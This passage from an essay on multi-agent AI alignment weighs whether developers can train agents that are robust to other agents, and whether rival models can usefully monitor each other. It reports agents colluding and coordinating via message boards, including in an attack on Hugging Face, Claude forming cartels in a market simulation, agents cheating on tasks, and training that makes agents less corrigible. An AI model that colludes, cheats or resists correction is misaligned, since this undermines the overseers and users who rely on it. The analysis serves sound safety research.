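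But the test assumes developers can guarantee that an agent will resist a bad example and keep deferring to people when the agents it deals with do not, and no developer can. If an agent behaves well alone and badly among other agents, the interaction has exposed an alignment problem in that agent, even though a regulator may also have to limit the damage. The same failure can therefore be both an alignment problem and a systemic risk.

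### Can agents be ready for any counterparty?

Optimists can reply that a developer doesn't need its rivals' models if its own agent is robust enough. The developer can simulate millions of counterparties, reset the agent's memory after each one and keep training until failures become rare. Belrose notes that even without access to the weights, being able to run many controlled experiments on a model would give developers an advantage that people lack when they try to influence another person.

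Akbir doubts that simulations can cover enough cases. A developer would have to search through combinations of situations and other agents' behaviour, including agents more capable than any it has. Training against a varied population has worked mainly in games of skill, where strategies have a clearer structure than they do in haggling.

An agent trained against simulated opponents may also learn to distrust partners who would have cooperated. This could happen if the developer builds the opponents to make the agent score as badly as possible, because they will then tend to be relentlessly hostile. Belrose similarly warns about training a model too hard against manipulation, citing Microsoft's Bing Chat, which called a user a potential threat to its integrity.

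Anthropic's experience with the Vending-Bench Arena fits this concern. Claude formed cartels there, and the company partly blamed this kind of training. Anderson adds that pressure to resist exploitation could make agents hold more firmly to their current goals and become less corrigible. A shopping agent should ignore a seller who tells it to spend more but obey the shopper when she tells it to stop. Training has to teach both, and an agent that ignores the shopper could still score well on a test that measures only resistance to pressure.

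Another reply is that AI systems can check each other. Pope and Belrose argued that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that this works only if each generation can properly align its successor. Monitoring that merely prevents a disaster today might fail with a much more capable model.

Rival developers' models could also check each other. A shop could have a Claude model review an OpenAI agent's orders before they become final, though this would miss errors that both models make. To find many interaction effects, the reviewer would also need records from both sides of a deal. A marketplace could provide these more easily than either company, by running several developers' models on its combined records.

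### What do the 2026 incidents show?

As far as public accounts show, the best-known incidents of agents working together in 2026 each involved only one developer's agents. OpenAI's agents used a message board during the attack on Hugging Face, and copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated during the British cybersecurity test. In September, Import AI (2026) reported another message board used by OpenAI agents and described a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some of those 100 agents began to cheat, and others tried to counter them.

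These cases are strong evidence that safe conduct by one agent does not ensure safe conduct by a group. They also give reason for caution about the white-box argument, because OpenAI had access to the weights of every agent involved in the Hugging Face attack and still didn't prevent it. However, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for those tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident therefore shows that a developer may not use the access it has, but it is weaker evidence of what a careful developer could achieve.

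OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to the problem, because it may have made them too willing to defer to other agents. If that is right, OpenAI could reduce the problem by retraining its agents, as the optimists would expect, and would not need a rival's help.

The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether groups with several developers' agents are more dangerous than groups from one developer. A mixed group could be safer if agents with similar training understand and trust one another's notes more easily. But nobody could retrain every member of a mixed group after something went wrong. Developers will probably discover this kind of failure among their own agents first, because they run many of them together and can search the records afterwards. Coordination between two companies' agents would be harder to spot, because each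 company would have only part of the record.
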